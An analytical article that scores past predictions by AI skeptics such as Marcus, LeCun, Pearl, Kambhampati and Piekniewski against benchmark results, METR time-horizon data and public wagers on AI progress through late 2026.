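Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, has argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. He and his colleagues introduced a test called PlanBench in 2022. Its best-known tasks involve stacking blocks, one block at a time. Suppose an orange block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have the blue block on the orange one. The left column below gives the solution:

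| Ordinary wording | Renamed version |
|---|---|
| Unstack orange from blue | Feast object A from object B |
| Put down orange | Succumb object A |
| Pick up blue | Attack object B |
| Stack blue on orange | Overcome object B from object A |

The right column shows the same plan in "Mystery Blocksworld", which replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones. The instructions still explain what each action requires and changes, so the logic is identical. A conventional planning program, which doesn't use the meaning of the words, does equally well on both versions.

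GPT-4 solved about 34% of the ordinary problems and 4.3% of the renamed ones. *PlanBench* (2022) attributes its successes on the ordinary problems to pattern matching, since reasoning should still have worked after the words changed. When Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 the translation of the new words back into ordinary ones, which should have removed most of the difficulty, it still solved only about 10% of the renamed problems. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* restated the group's belief that planning "cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone".

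The same group then tested OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1-preview. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, far more than earlier models. It also did better than people. In an earlier study, only 78% of 50 volunteers had produced a valid plan. The model solved 52.8% of the renamed problems and 37.3% when random strings replaced the words, where earlier models had scored zero. But it solved only about 24% of ordinary problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, and it often produced plans for goals that were impossible to reach.

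Later models narrowed the gap further. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Renaming still lowered GPT-5's performance, though by less than it had for earlier models. Kambhampati had also doubted that language models could improve their plans by criticizing them. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports significant gains from self-criticism on stacking problems, with no outside program to check the plans.

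Kambhampati treats models like o1 as a new kind of system, which he calls "large reasoning models". His claim about language models holds if these are excluded, but if the term includes models with further training in reasoning, the claim was wrong for short problems within about two years. The verdict on it is therefore mixed. The statement about "approximate retrieval" can't be scored, because a critic can decide that any model that plans well must be doing more than retrieving.

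### Pearl and curve fitting

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, made his case with mathematics and built no benchmark. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, he said that all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting". He meant that networks find associations in data, while questions about causes require more than associations.

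Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. The first is about association, such as how likely a storm is when the barometer is low. The second is about intervention, such as how likely a storm would be if someone forced the needle down. The third is about counterfactuals, such as whether yesterday's storm would have happened if the air pressure had not fallen.

A small example shows why observations may not answer a question about intervention. Two lights, X and Y, are always either both on or both off, and each is on half the time. In machine A, X controls Y. In machine B, Y controls X. An observer sees the same thing in both cases: whenever X is on, Y is on. Now someone switches X on by hand, which Pearl writes as *do*(X on):

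Machine A: P(Y on | *do*(X on)) = 1

Machine B: P(Y on | *do*(X on)) = 1/2

No network, however large, can determine from the observations alone which machine produced them. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that almost all causal systems have this problem.

Tests of causal reasoning in language models gave conflicting results. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two things causes the other, such as altitude and temperature, and it was right about 97% of the time. It saw only the names of the quantities, not measurements, so it could rely on what people had written about them. Zhijing Jin and colleagues wrote about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that required formal causal calculations, often about invented situations. GPT-4 got about 62% right, and about 70% when the prompt led it through the steps. In another study by Jin and colleagues, models trained to deduce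 causes from correlations failed once the researchers renamed the variables, much as GPT-4 had with the blocks.

These tests measured models from before the reasoning systems of late 2024, so the low scores are weak evidence about current models. The high scores do not refute Pearl's mathematics, because books contain many causal statements and reports of experiments, and a model trained on them has learned from much more than passive observation. Pearl acknowledged this in 2023. A model that can act can also run its own experiments. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to press buttons to find out what they do, which is intervention in Pearl's sense.

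Pearl's claim is correct for a network that only observes, but wrong as a forecast that deep learning could not answer causal questions. The tests have not settled how well models can detect hidden causes in new data when nobody has written down the answer and experiments are impossible.

### Moved goalposts or normal science

| Test or claim | Launch | Designer's claim | Early score | Human level reached | Verdict |
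|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | Passing requires common sense | 58% in 2016 (chance is about 50%) | Nearly, in Nov. 2019 | Miss |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov. 2019 | Language models are a detour (2024) | About 20% in 2020 | Dec. 2024 (average), Feb. 2026 (best) | Mixed |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar. 2025 | o3 will score under 30% | About 3% | Dec. 2025 (average, public puzzles) | Hit |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar. 2026 | Models will need more moves than people | 0.5% | Sept. 2026 | Miss |
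| PlanBench | June 2022 | Language models cannot plan by themselves | GPT-4: 34% ordinary, 4% renamed | Sept. 2024 (ordinary wording) | Mixed |
| Pearl's argument | 2018 | Curve fitting cannot answer causal questions | No test of his own | No agreed baseline | Mixed |

Enthusiasts often accuse test designers of moving the goalposts when models pass a test and the designers release a harder one. The accusation is fair if a designer says that passing will show some ability and then denies it once a machine passes. The Winograd challenge comes closest to this, because its creators decided only after models had beaten it that it did not measure common sense. In their defense, the creators acknowledged their mistake in print, along with the warnings that Hofstadter and several others had given them years earlier.

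Chollet has a better defense. In December 2024, before any model had beaten the later tests, he wrote that passing ARC would not amount to AGI. He also proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion, a harder test is a legitimate way to look for what is still missing, provided that the old result still counts as a pass.

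The criterion is weak because it lets the designer search for whatever current models do worst. As with Marcus's forecast that GPT-4 would still fail on some question, finding another such task is not surprising. How long each test lasts is more informative. Models took about five years to reach the average person's level on ARC-AGI-1, nine months on ARC-AGI-2 and six months to match the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but a forecast that the gap would last would have failed sooner with each new test.

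The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas. In March 2026 it wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". That November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Faisal reports that the foundation counts this as working exhaustively through a problem that people had already formalized. The distinction between that and innovation may be sound, but the foundation applied it to the proof only afterward. In a wager with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus listed the tasks in advance, which avoided having to decide afterward what should count.

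## Claims that progress would stall

Some critics have claimed that a whole approach was near its limit. These claims are harder to score than benchmark results because progress has no agreed unit and most critics hedged with words like "may" and "perhaps". The table lists the best-known examples and some of what followed.

| Claim | Within one year | Within three years | Within five years | Verdict |
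|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, Jan. 2018: deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | BERT, a Google language model, sets records on reading tests | GPT-3; AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures | ChatGPT | Miss |
| Piekniewski, May 2018: an AI winter is coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later" | GPT-2; networks beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 | GPT-3; AlphaFold 2 | GPT-4 | Mixed |
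| Marcus, Mar. 2022: "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" | ChatGPT | Reasoning models such as o3 | Due Mar. 2027 | Miss |
| Marcus, Dec. 2024: would "bet a lot" on returns diminishing "now or very soon" | o3; five of six problems solved at the Mathematical Olympiad | Due Dec. 2027 | Due Dec. 2029 | Mixed |
| LeCun, Jan. 2025: within five years "nobody in their right mind" will build AI around language models | Language models still dominate | Due Jan. 2028 | Due Jan. 2030 | Open |

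### Ten limits from January 2018

Gary Marcus made the first claim in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He thought deep learning needed other techniques beside it to reach AGI, though he did not expect it to disappear. The essay opens by quoting François Chollet, who had said a few weeks earlier that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. The month the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks forecast that the press would soon declare the era of deep learning over.

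Marcus listed ten limits and qualified nine of them with "thus far". The list was mostly accurate about the networks of 2018. But he also used it to argue that researchers had to look for different kinds of solutions, so it is fair to ask which limits lasted.

| Limit in 2018 | State in December 2026 | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | Models learn a new word from one definition, but only after training on trillions of words | Mixed |
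| Transfers little to new situations | One model does thousands of kinds of task, though altered problems still caused errors in 2025 | Mixed |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Models handle nested clauses and write deeply nested programs | Miss |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Models routinely infer what a text leaves unstated | Miss |
| Is not transparent | Researchers can trace some computations but cannot explain most answers | Hit |
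| Is poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Models pick up a great deal of common knowledge from text | Miss |
| Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Models answer many causal questions, but finding hidden causes in new data is unsettled | Mixed |
| Presumes a stable world | A model's knowledge ages after training, though it can search for recent facts | Mixed |
| Gives answers that cannot be fully trusted | Models still state falsehoods with confidence | Hit |
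| Is difficult to engineer with | Developers build on models easily but cannot guarantee their behavior | Mixed |

The two clear hits were about whether the systems could be trusted, while the three misses were about what they could do. Marcus's examples show how quickly systems overcame some of the limits he described. He defined a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 and wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from such a definition. In 2020 GPT-3's developers showed it using invented words correctly after a single definition. Marcus also asked how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote, "No training set will tell us that." Chatbots now give usable answers to such questions.

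Marcus also warned in the essay that if driverless cars disappointed, all of AI "could be in for a sharp downturn" in popularity and funding. Driverless cars arrived years later than their makers had promised, and several companies gave up, but the money moved to language models instead.

### The winter forecast of May 2018

An AI winter is a period when interest in the field and funding for it collapse. Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, predicted one in a blog post that drew nearly 250,000 views and that VentureBeat republished as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018). Some of his evidence was weak. He took the drop in Andrew Ng's Twitter posts, from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018, as a sign that a leading enthusiast had lost confidence.

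His argument about scale was better. He supposed that some networks now had a thousand times as many weights as AlexNet, but they were plainly not a thousand times as capable. Image classifiers had mostly stopped improving once they used 100 times AlexNet's computing power. He wrote that more computing power would help only with ten times more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply. But he overlooked ordinary text, and nine months later OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned from millions of unlabeled web pages.

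Piekniewski reviewed his forecast that October in *AI winter* (2018). He was right that driverless cars were falling behind schedule. Elon Musk had promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by that summer, but none had. Piekniewski also mocked OpenAI for losing a Dota 2 match to human players and noted that the game Montezuma's Revenge was still unsolved. Three days later he added that OpenAI had apparently solved it, and the following April OpenAI's Dota 2 system beat the world champions.

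He compared a winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come but at an unpredictable time. That forecast is still open, because a winter in 2040 would confirm it. But he also wrote "perhaps sooner rather than later", which was wrong, so the verdict is mixed. *The prospect of an AI winter* gives a checkable definition of a winter, a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI, and estimates a 5% chance of one by 2030. Sales, meanwhile, have grown. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Revenue growth doesn't show whether these companies are profitable, so Marcus's forecasts of a financial collapse need separate grading.

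### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus returned to the subject in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on March 10, 2022. By then Jared Kaplan's group at OpenAI had published its "scaling laws", which described how prediction error fell smoothly as language models grew. Marcus objected that the laws measured how well a model predicts words, which he did not consider the same as comprehension, and that they were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He also cited DeepMind's finding with Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, that size helped less with reasoning and common sense than with other tasks.

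GPT-4 came out a year and four days after the article. Gopher had scored 60% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GPT-4 scored 86%. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size. But it reported that the model's exam results came mainly from learning to predict text, the first stage of training, and that later training on human ratings had little effect on them. So the scaling that Marcus thought might already be faltering probably produced at least one more large advance.

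Marcus graded the article himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He called it "right on the money" and said he would only update the examples and slightly soften the title. He marked many of its sentences "still true". Many of these, such as the statement that deep learning systems "frequently succumb to stupid errors", would remain true even if the errors became much rarer, so his grades can hardly show whether there was progress. They do confirm that the problems of trust he listed in 2018 had not gone away.

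In December 2024, two weeks before OpenAI announced o3, Marcus made a clearer forecast in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He said he would "bet a lot" that the returns on large language models were diminishing or would be very soon. He insisted that he had always expected AGI eventually, and that the dispute was about whether more data and computing power alone could produce it.

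### LeCun's three to five years

At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the large language model a shelf life of "probably three to five years", according to the World Economic Forum transcript *Debating Technology*. He said that after five years nobody sensible would use one as the central component of an AI system. The three to five years end between January 2028 and January 2030.

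LeCun named four things that language models could not do: understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason, and make complex plans. He supported the forecast with a calculation. A large language model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

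Text: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has therefore taken in as much data as the model, whose training text would take a person several hundred thousand years to read. LeCun concluded that text alone will never produce human-level AI. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, whereas text is already a condensed record of what people know. Developers have also stopped relying on text alone, so the calculation applies to a kind of system that few of them still build.

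He later repeated the forecast but changed its emphasis. In January 2025 he had granted that the models could solve equations, but he listed reasoning and planning among the things they could not do and said of AI agents that "nobody knows how to do it". At Davos a year later, Fortune (2026) reported, he called the industry "completely LLM-pilled" and attributed the models' success to the fact that "language is easy". In an October 2026 talk that 凤凰网 covered, he accepted their success in programming and mathematics and based his argument on robots and driverless cars.

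The forecast is unresolved. Nearly two years in, language models are still the central component of the leading systems, and nothing has begun to displace them. The phrase "central component" may make the forecast hard to judge in 2030. If the best systems then combine a language model with a world model of the kind LeCun is building, each side will be able to say that its part is the central one.

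### How fast progress went

The longest-running measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt every task about six times. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

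GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, according to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, soon after LeCun's talk. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, some 14 times as long. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubles every 196 days over the whole series and every 131 days from 2023 on. If *d* is the doubling time in days,

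growth per year = 2^(365/*d*)

which gives a factor of about 3.6 for the whole series and 6.9 for the recent years. A stall would appear as a longer doubling time, and the doubling time has become shorter. Even people who followed the series closely expected less. One forecaster, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, had guessed a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. Opus 4.6 came close to that lower figure by February.

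The measure has serious limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. It also warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few long tasks. By May 2026 the best models had reached that range.

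METR then tried another method, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) lists the main reservations. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted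 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even the lowest estimate is above 1, so none indicates a slowdown.

Results outside the benchmarks also suggest that progress has not stalled. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, how Claude had translated about 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

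### Did scaling alone stall?

The critics' best defense is that the old method of improving language models did stall, and progress continued only because developers changed the method. Until about 2024, developers mainly improved the models by making them larger and training them on more text. Then they added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out many attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Models trained this way learn to reason at length before answering, so they can use more computing power on a hard question. Developers also let models search the web, run programs and submit proofs to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

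The evidence partly supports this. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, without the new training in reasoning. On a contest for strong high school mathematicians it scored about 37%, against 9% for GPT-4o. The much cheaper o3-mini, which had the new training, scored 87%. The new training clearly helped more than the added size, though size helped too. METR's finding about Anthropic also fits, since its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration.

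Progress can also continue despite diminishing returns. In Kaplan's scaling law of 2020, prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the error by only about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% requires another tenfold increase. Returns in this sense were diminishing from the beginning, while models went from writing broken sentences to passing exams. Marcus was therefore right in his bet of December 2024 if he meant the gain from each additional dollar spent on predicting text, but wrong if he meant the pace at which language models improve.

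The defense also narrows the original claim. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 article was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and much of it was. But its title was about deep learning, and a language model trained with reinforcement learning is still a deep network that learns by adjusting its weights. The narrower claim, that a model like GPT-3 would never reach AGI just by growing, will probably stay open because nobody is still trying to reach AGI that way.

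Progress from reinforcement learning could stall as well. *METR time horizons* attributes the faster pace since 2024 to this method, which developers could expand quickly because it started from a small share of their computing budget. Once it takes up a large share, the argument goes, progress should return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. METR found no sign of this at Anthropic by October 2026 and saw no obvious bottleneck in the year ahead.

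### What the critics recommended before the change

A critic who had named the missing ingredients in advance would deserve credit even if the word "wall" was wrong. Marcus wrote about most of them in 2018 or 2022:

| Ingredient | What Marcus wrote beforehand | Did he recommend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by predicting unlabeled data | Useful, but "no advance" toward open-ended inference (2018) | No |
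| Reinforcement learning | Success at Atari games was superficial (2018) | No |
| Reasoning at run time | AlphaGo succeeded by combining a network with a search through possible moves (2022) | In part |
| Running programs | Combine deep learning with symbolic systems (2018, 2022) | Yes, in general terms |
| Proof checkers | Symbols are better suited to formal verification, which safety requires (2022) | In part |

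The first row matters most. In 2018 Marcus argued that LeCun's proposal to train networks on video by having them predict the next frame would still leave "data hungry systems that lack explicit variables". Large language models apply the same idea to text by predicting the next word, and everything added to them later depends on what they learn that way. LeCun, a skeptic within the field, made the better forecast, although he proposed using video and the method succeeded with text. Piekniewski also recommended prediction, of everything a system perceives together with its own actions, but he wrote that he had "no idea" what would come after deep learning.

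LeCun's forecasts about later additions to language models were less accurate. At Davos in 2025 he described efforts to add memory, reasoning and planning as attempts to "bolt some warts on them", and said that doing these things properly would require a different kind of system. Those efforts produced most of the gains of the next two years.

### Who gets the credit for tools

A language model that writes and runs a program is neurosymbolic in the sense used here, and some people count the success of such models as a win for Marcus. *Gary Marcus*, an entry in an online guide to AI, quotes him saying that systems with reasoning steps and tools had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI". In his 2024 report card, he made the same claim about models that look up documents before answering and about AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a symbolic program for geometry.

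Marcus has a good case against the leading connectionists of the 2010s. In his Nautilus article, he recounts that Geoffrey Hinton compared symbols to the aether, the substance physicists once wrongly believed carried light, and told European leaders that investing further in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake". Marcus recommended hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods throughout that period, when doing so was unfashionable.

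But connectionists had also published the idea, in a version that resembles today's systems more closely than Marcus's. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Hinton discussed how a person multiplies two three-digit numbers. People usually can't do this in their heads, so they keep track of the digits on paper. Each step then requires only recognizing a familiar pattern, such as 3 × 2, and writing down the result. On this view, a network needs no built-in symbols if it learns to use external ones, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning or runs a program. Marcus had more often called for symbolic operations inside the architecture, though his general appeals for hybrids cover both designs.

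The Mathematical Olympiad provides a rough test of how much the outside programs contribute. In 2024 DeepMind solved four of the six problems with two neurosymbolic systems, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, the second of which used a proof checker. A year later experimental models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of six by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic program. Marcus could reply that written mathematics is itself symbol manipulation, but then neural networks learned symbol manipulation from examples, which he had doubted they could do. For the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, however, the agents depended on a checker to reject their mistakes. Marcus was right that combining networks with symbolic programs would be valuable, particularly where an answer has to be trustworthy, but networks have needed such programs much less for reasoning than he expected.

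## Wagers between skeptics and believers

In December 2024, Gary Marcus wrote that he would "bet a lot" on diminishing returns, but he gave no amount, opponent or way to settle the question. By the end of the month, he had made a bet on AI with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. That bet had ten tasks, a deadline and a panel of judges.

A wager is usually better evidence of what someone expects than an essay. The two sides have to agree beforehand on a date and on what will count as winning, and each has a reason to object to wording that the other could stretch later. Because the loser pays, people have some reason not to bet on opinions they don't hold.

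The stakes also give a clue to how confident each side is. Someone who risks an amount *R* to win an amount *W* gains on average only if

chance of winning > *R* ÷ (*R* + *W*)

At equal stakes the threshold is 50%, so a person who is certain and a person who is 51% sure could both accept the same bet. The formula also assumes that people bet for the money. When the stake is $100 or a dinner, they may bet for fun or attention.

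Few researchers bet. *Betting on Bets*, a column by Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker in an AI association's magazine, reports that everyone they approached liked the idea of scientific betting, but almost nobody offered a bet. The few who do bet are probably more confident than the average critic, or fonder of publicity. The terms can also favor one side, especially if that side picked the tasks. A lost bet is weak evidence about skepticism itself, since forecasters with no objection to neural networks have also lost bets on AI.

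### Two dinners at Bell Labs

In March 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik of Bell Labs signed two bets about neural networks, each for a fancy dinner. Yann LeCun signed as witness. Jackel headed the adaptive systems research group. Vapnik was the leading proponent of the support vector machine, a rival method that compares a new input with stored training examples and learns only one layer of weights. Support vector machines had a much better theory behind them than neural networks.

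Geoffrey Hinton described the bets in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. In the first, Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. He meant a theory with clear conditions for when a network will succeed and bounds on how large its errors can be. Vapnik bet against this and added that he would still win if he found the theory himself. In the second, Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995.

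Each man lost the bet he had proposed. The theory was still missing well after 2000. LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, acknowledged that the usual training method had no good theoretical guarantees, but told his colleagues to use it anyway because it worked. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015), a report on a conference where Vapnik had criticized deep learning, still described the mathematics behind its success as "elusive".

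Vapnik lost the second bet just as clearly. In 2003 a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, misread 0.6% of a standard set of handwritten digits. A support vector machine trained with the same kind of distorted extra examples misread 0.8%. On a harder set of objects against cluttered backgrounds, LeCun reported error rates of 7.8% for a convolutional network and 43.3% for a support vector machine. He had helped develop these networks and chose the comparisons himself, but one sensible user was enough to disprove Vapnik's claim that "nobody" sensible would use them. Companies were also using neural networks to detect credit card fraud.

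Vapnik might have won a differently worded bet. Hinton recalls that by the late 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, so a bet on what most of them would be using in 2005 would have been much safer. At Davos in 2025, LeCun used almost the same words as Vapnik's bet when he said that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would build AI around language models. If he meant it as literally as Vapnik's bet was written, he could be proved wrong just as easily.

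Vapnik therefore made one correct forecast and one incorrect one. The correct forecast wasn't very surprising, because five years is a short time to find a mathematical theory, and his extra condition protected him if he found it himself. Hinton thought both men had been wrong about what was holding networks back. He believed the obstacle was practical, because computers were thousands of times too slow and labeled datasets hundreds of times too small. AlexNet's success that same year supports his view.

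### Ravens, llamas and lipstick

Scott Alexander made his bet in June 2022, soon after OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL-E 2. The program drew attractive pictures but often attached details to the wrong thing. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, for example, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander guessed that a few months of research would fix most such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that the program made these mistakes because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

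Marcus agreed with Vitor. That April, according to *Gary Marcus*, he had written that his article about deep learning hitting a wall was really about compositionality, the ability to combine parts into the right whole, and that there would be "No AGI without it".

Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. He and Vitor agreed on five prompts:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library and, perched on her shoulder, a raven with a key in its beak
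2. Oil painting: a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell tied to its tail
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space who holds a fox with lipstick on
5. Pixel art: a farmer with a red basketball, inside a cathedral

On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

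| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| Sept. 2022 | Google Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| Sept. 2022 | Google Imagen | Surge, a data-labeling company | 1 |
| Jan. 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Edwin Chen of Surge | 2 |
| Dec. 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern confirming the win | 5 |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won the three-year bet in three months. His readers disagreed, and Surge's raters accepted only the picture of the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. Marcus had also objected, and Alexander acknowledged that he had made sensible points about how sure anyone can be after five examples.

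Other people also expected a win too soon. Prediction market users put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some were furious when Chen accepted only two of DALL-E 3's pictures. A later test, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, found the results "fairly convincing" but cautioned that a strict judge might not consider the basketball red enough. In June 2025, GPT-4o got all five pictures right on the first try, which ended the argument.

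The terms required very little reliability. Suppose a model draws only one image in ten correctly. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and if this holds separately for each prompt, the chance of passing three or more of the five is about 77%. A model that was usually wrong could therefore have won the bet. GPT-4o did far better than this, so the lenient rule did not decide the result.

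Vitor's prediction was wrong on the terms he agreed to. His broader claim about "truly solving" the problem is harder to grade, because someone can always write a longer prompt. Alexander tried one with a fox that wore lipstick, held a red basketball, read a newspaper with a particular headline and had a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. GPT-4o still couldn't get it quite right. Alexander was also wrong in his first forecast, that most of the problems would disappear in a few months. He won because he had given himself three years.

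### An offer to Elon Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not, and drew up five tasks with Ernest Davis. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, that others raised the pool to $500,000, and that Musk did not respond. It also reports that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

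Musk did not respond, so the offer never became a wager. His silence is weak evidence about what he believed, because the sum was trivial to him and he may have seen no reason to spend time on it. But the offer contains a dated forecast, and its tasks are specific enough to check.

| Task for 2029 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives | Probably within reach |
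| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably within reach |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not shown |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a nonexpert | Disputable |
| Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very probably within reach |

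The evidence is thinnest for films. In February 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model locating events in a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton, but finding a scene is easier than explaining why a character lied. There is a good test for novels. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical statements about recent novels, one true and one false. The best model, GPT-4o, judged both statements correctly for about 56% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Readers of the books found this easy. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so success is likely, though "reliably" requires more than usually being right.

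People could argue at length about whether AI has completed the coding task. Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun with Claude was more than fifty times as long as the task requires. But Claude worked from an existing program, which is much more precise than a plain-language description, and an experienced engineer supervised it. The task also requires the code to be "bug-free", which testing can't establish and few human programmers could achieve.

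AI has failed most clearly at cooking. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens it had never seen before, which is still far from cooking a meal in one. This fits LeCun's complaint that AI has advanced much less in the physical world than in language.

The proof task has the strongest evidence in its favor, as the Brundage bet will show. If it and the two reading and viewing tasks succeed, Marcus would lose even if robots still could not cook. The forecast stays open until the deadline, but it is going badly for him. Alexander noted in 2022 that users of the forecasting site Metaculus already thought Musk would probably win if he accepted. Marcus and Wadhwa deserve some credit for offering a real-money bet that they might well lose.

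### Marcus against Brundage

In his bet with Brundage, Marcus reused four of the five earlier tasks and dropped the cooking task so that the result would not depend on advances in robotics. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024), Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and otherwise Marcus wins.

A panel of judges chosen by both men will decide the bet. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone and can take months. They may count a task as feasible if no company has attempted it, provided the cost would be modest, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring to each task is allowed.

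Marcus would donate $2,000 if he lost and Brundage $20,000. Brundage therefore needs a chance of winning above

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

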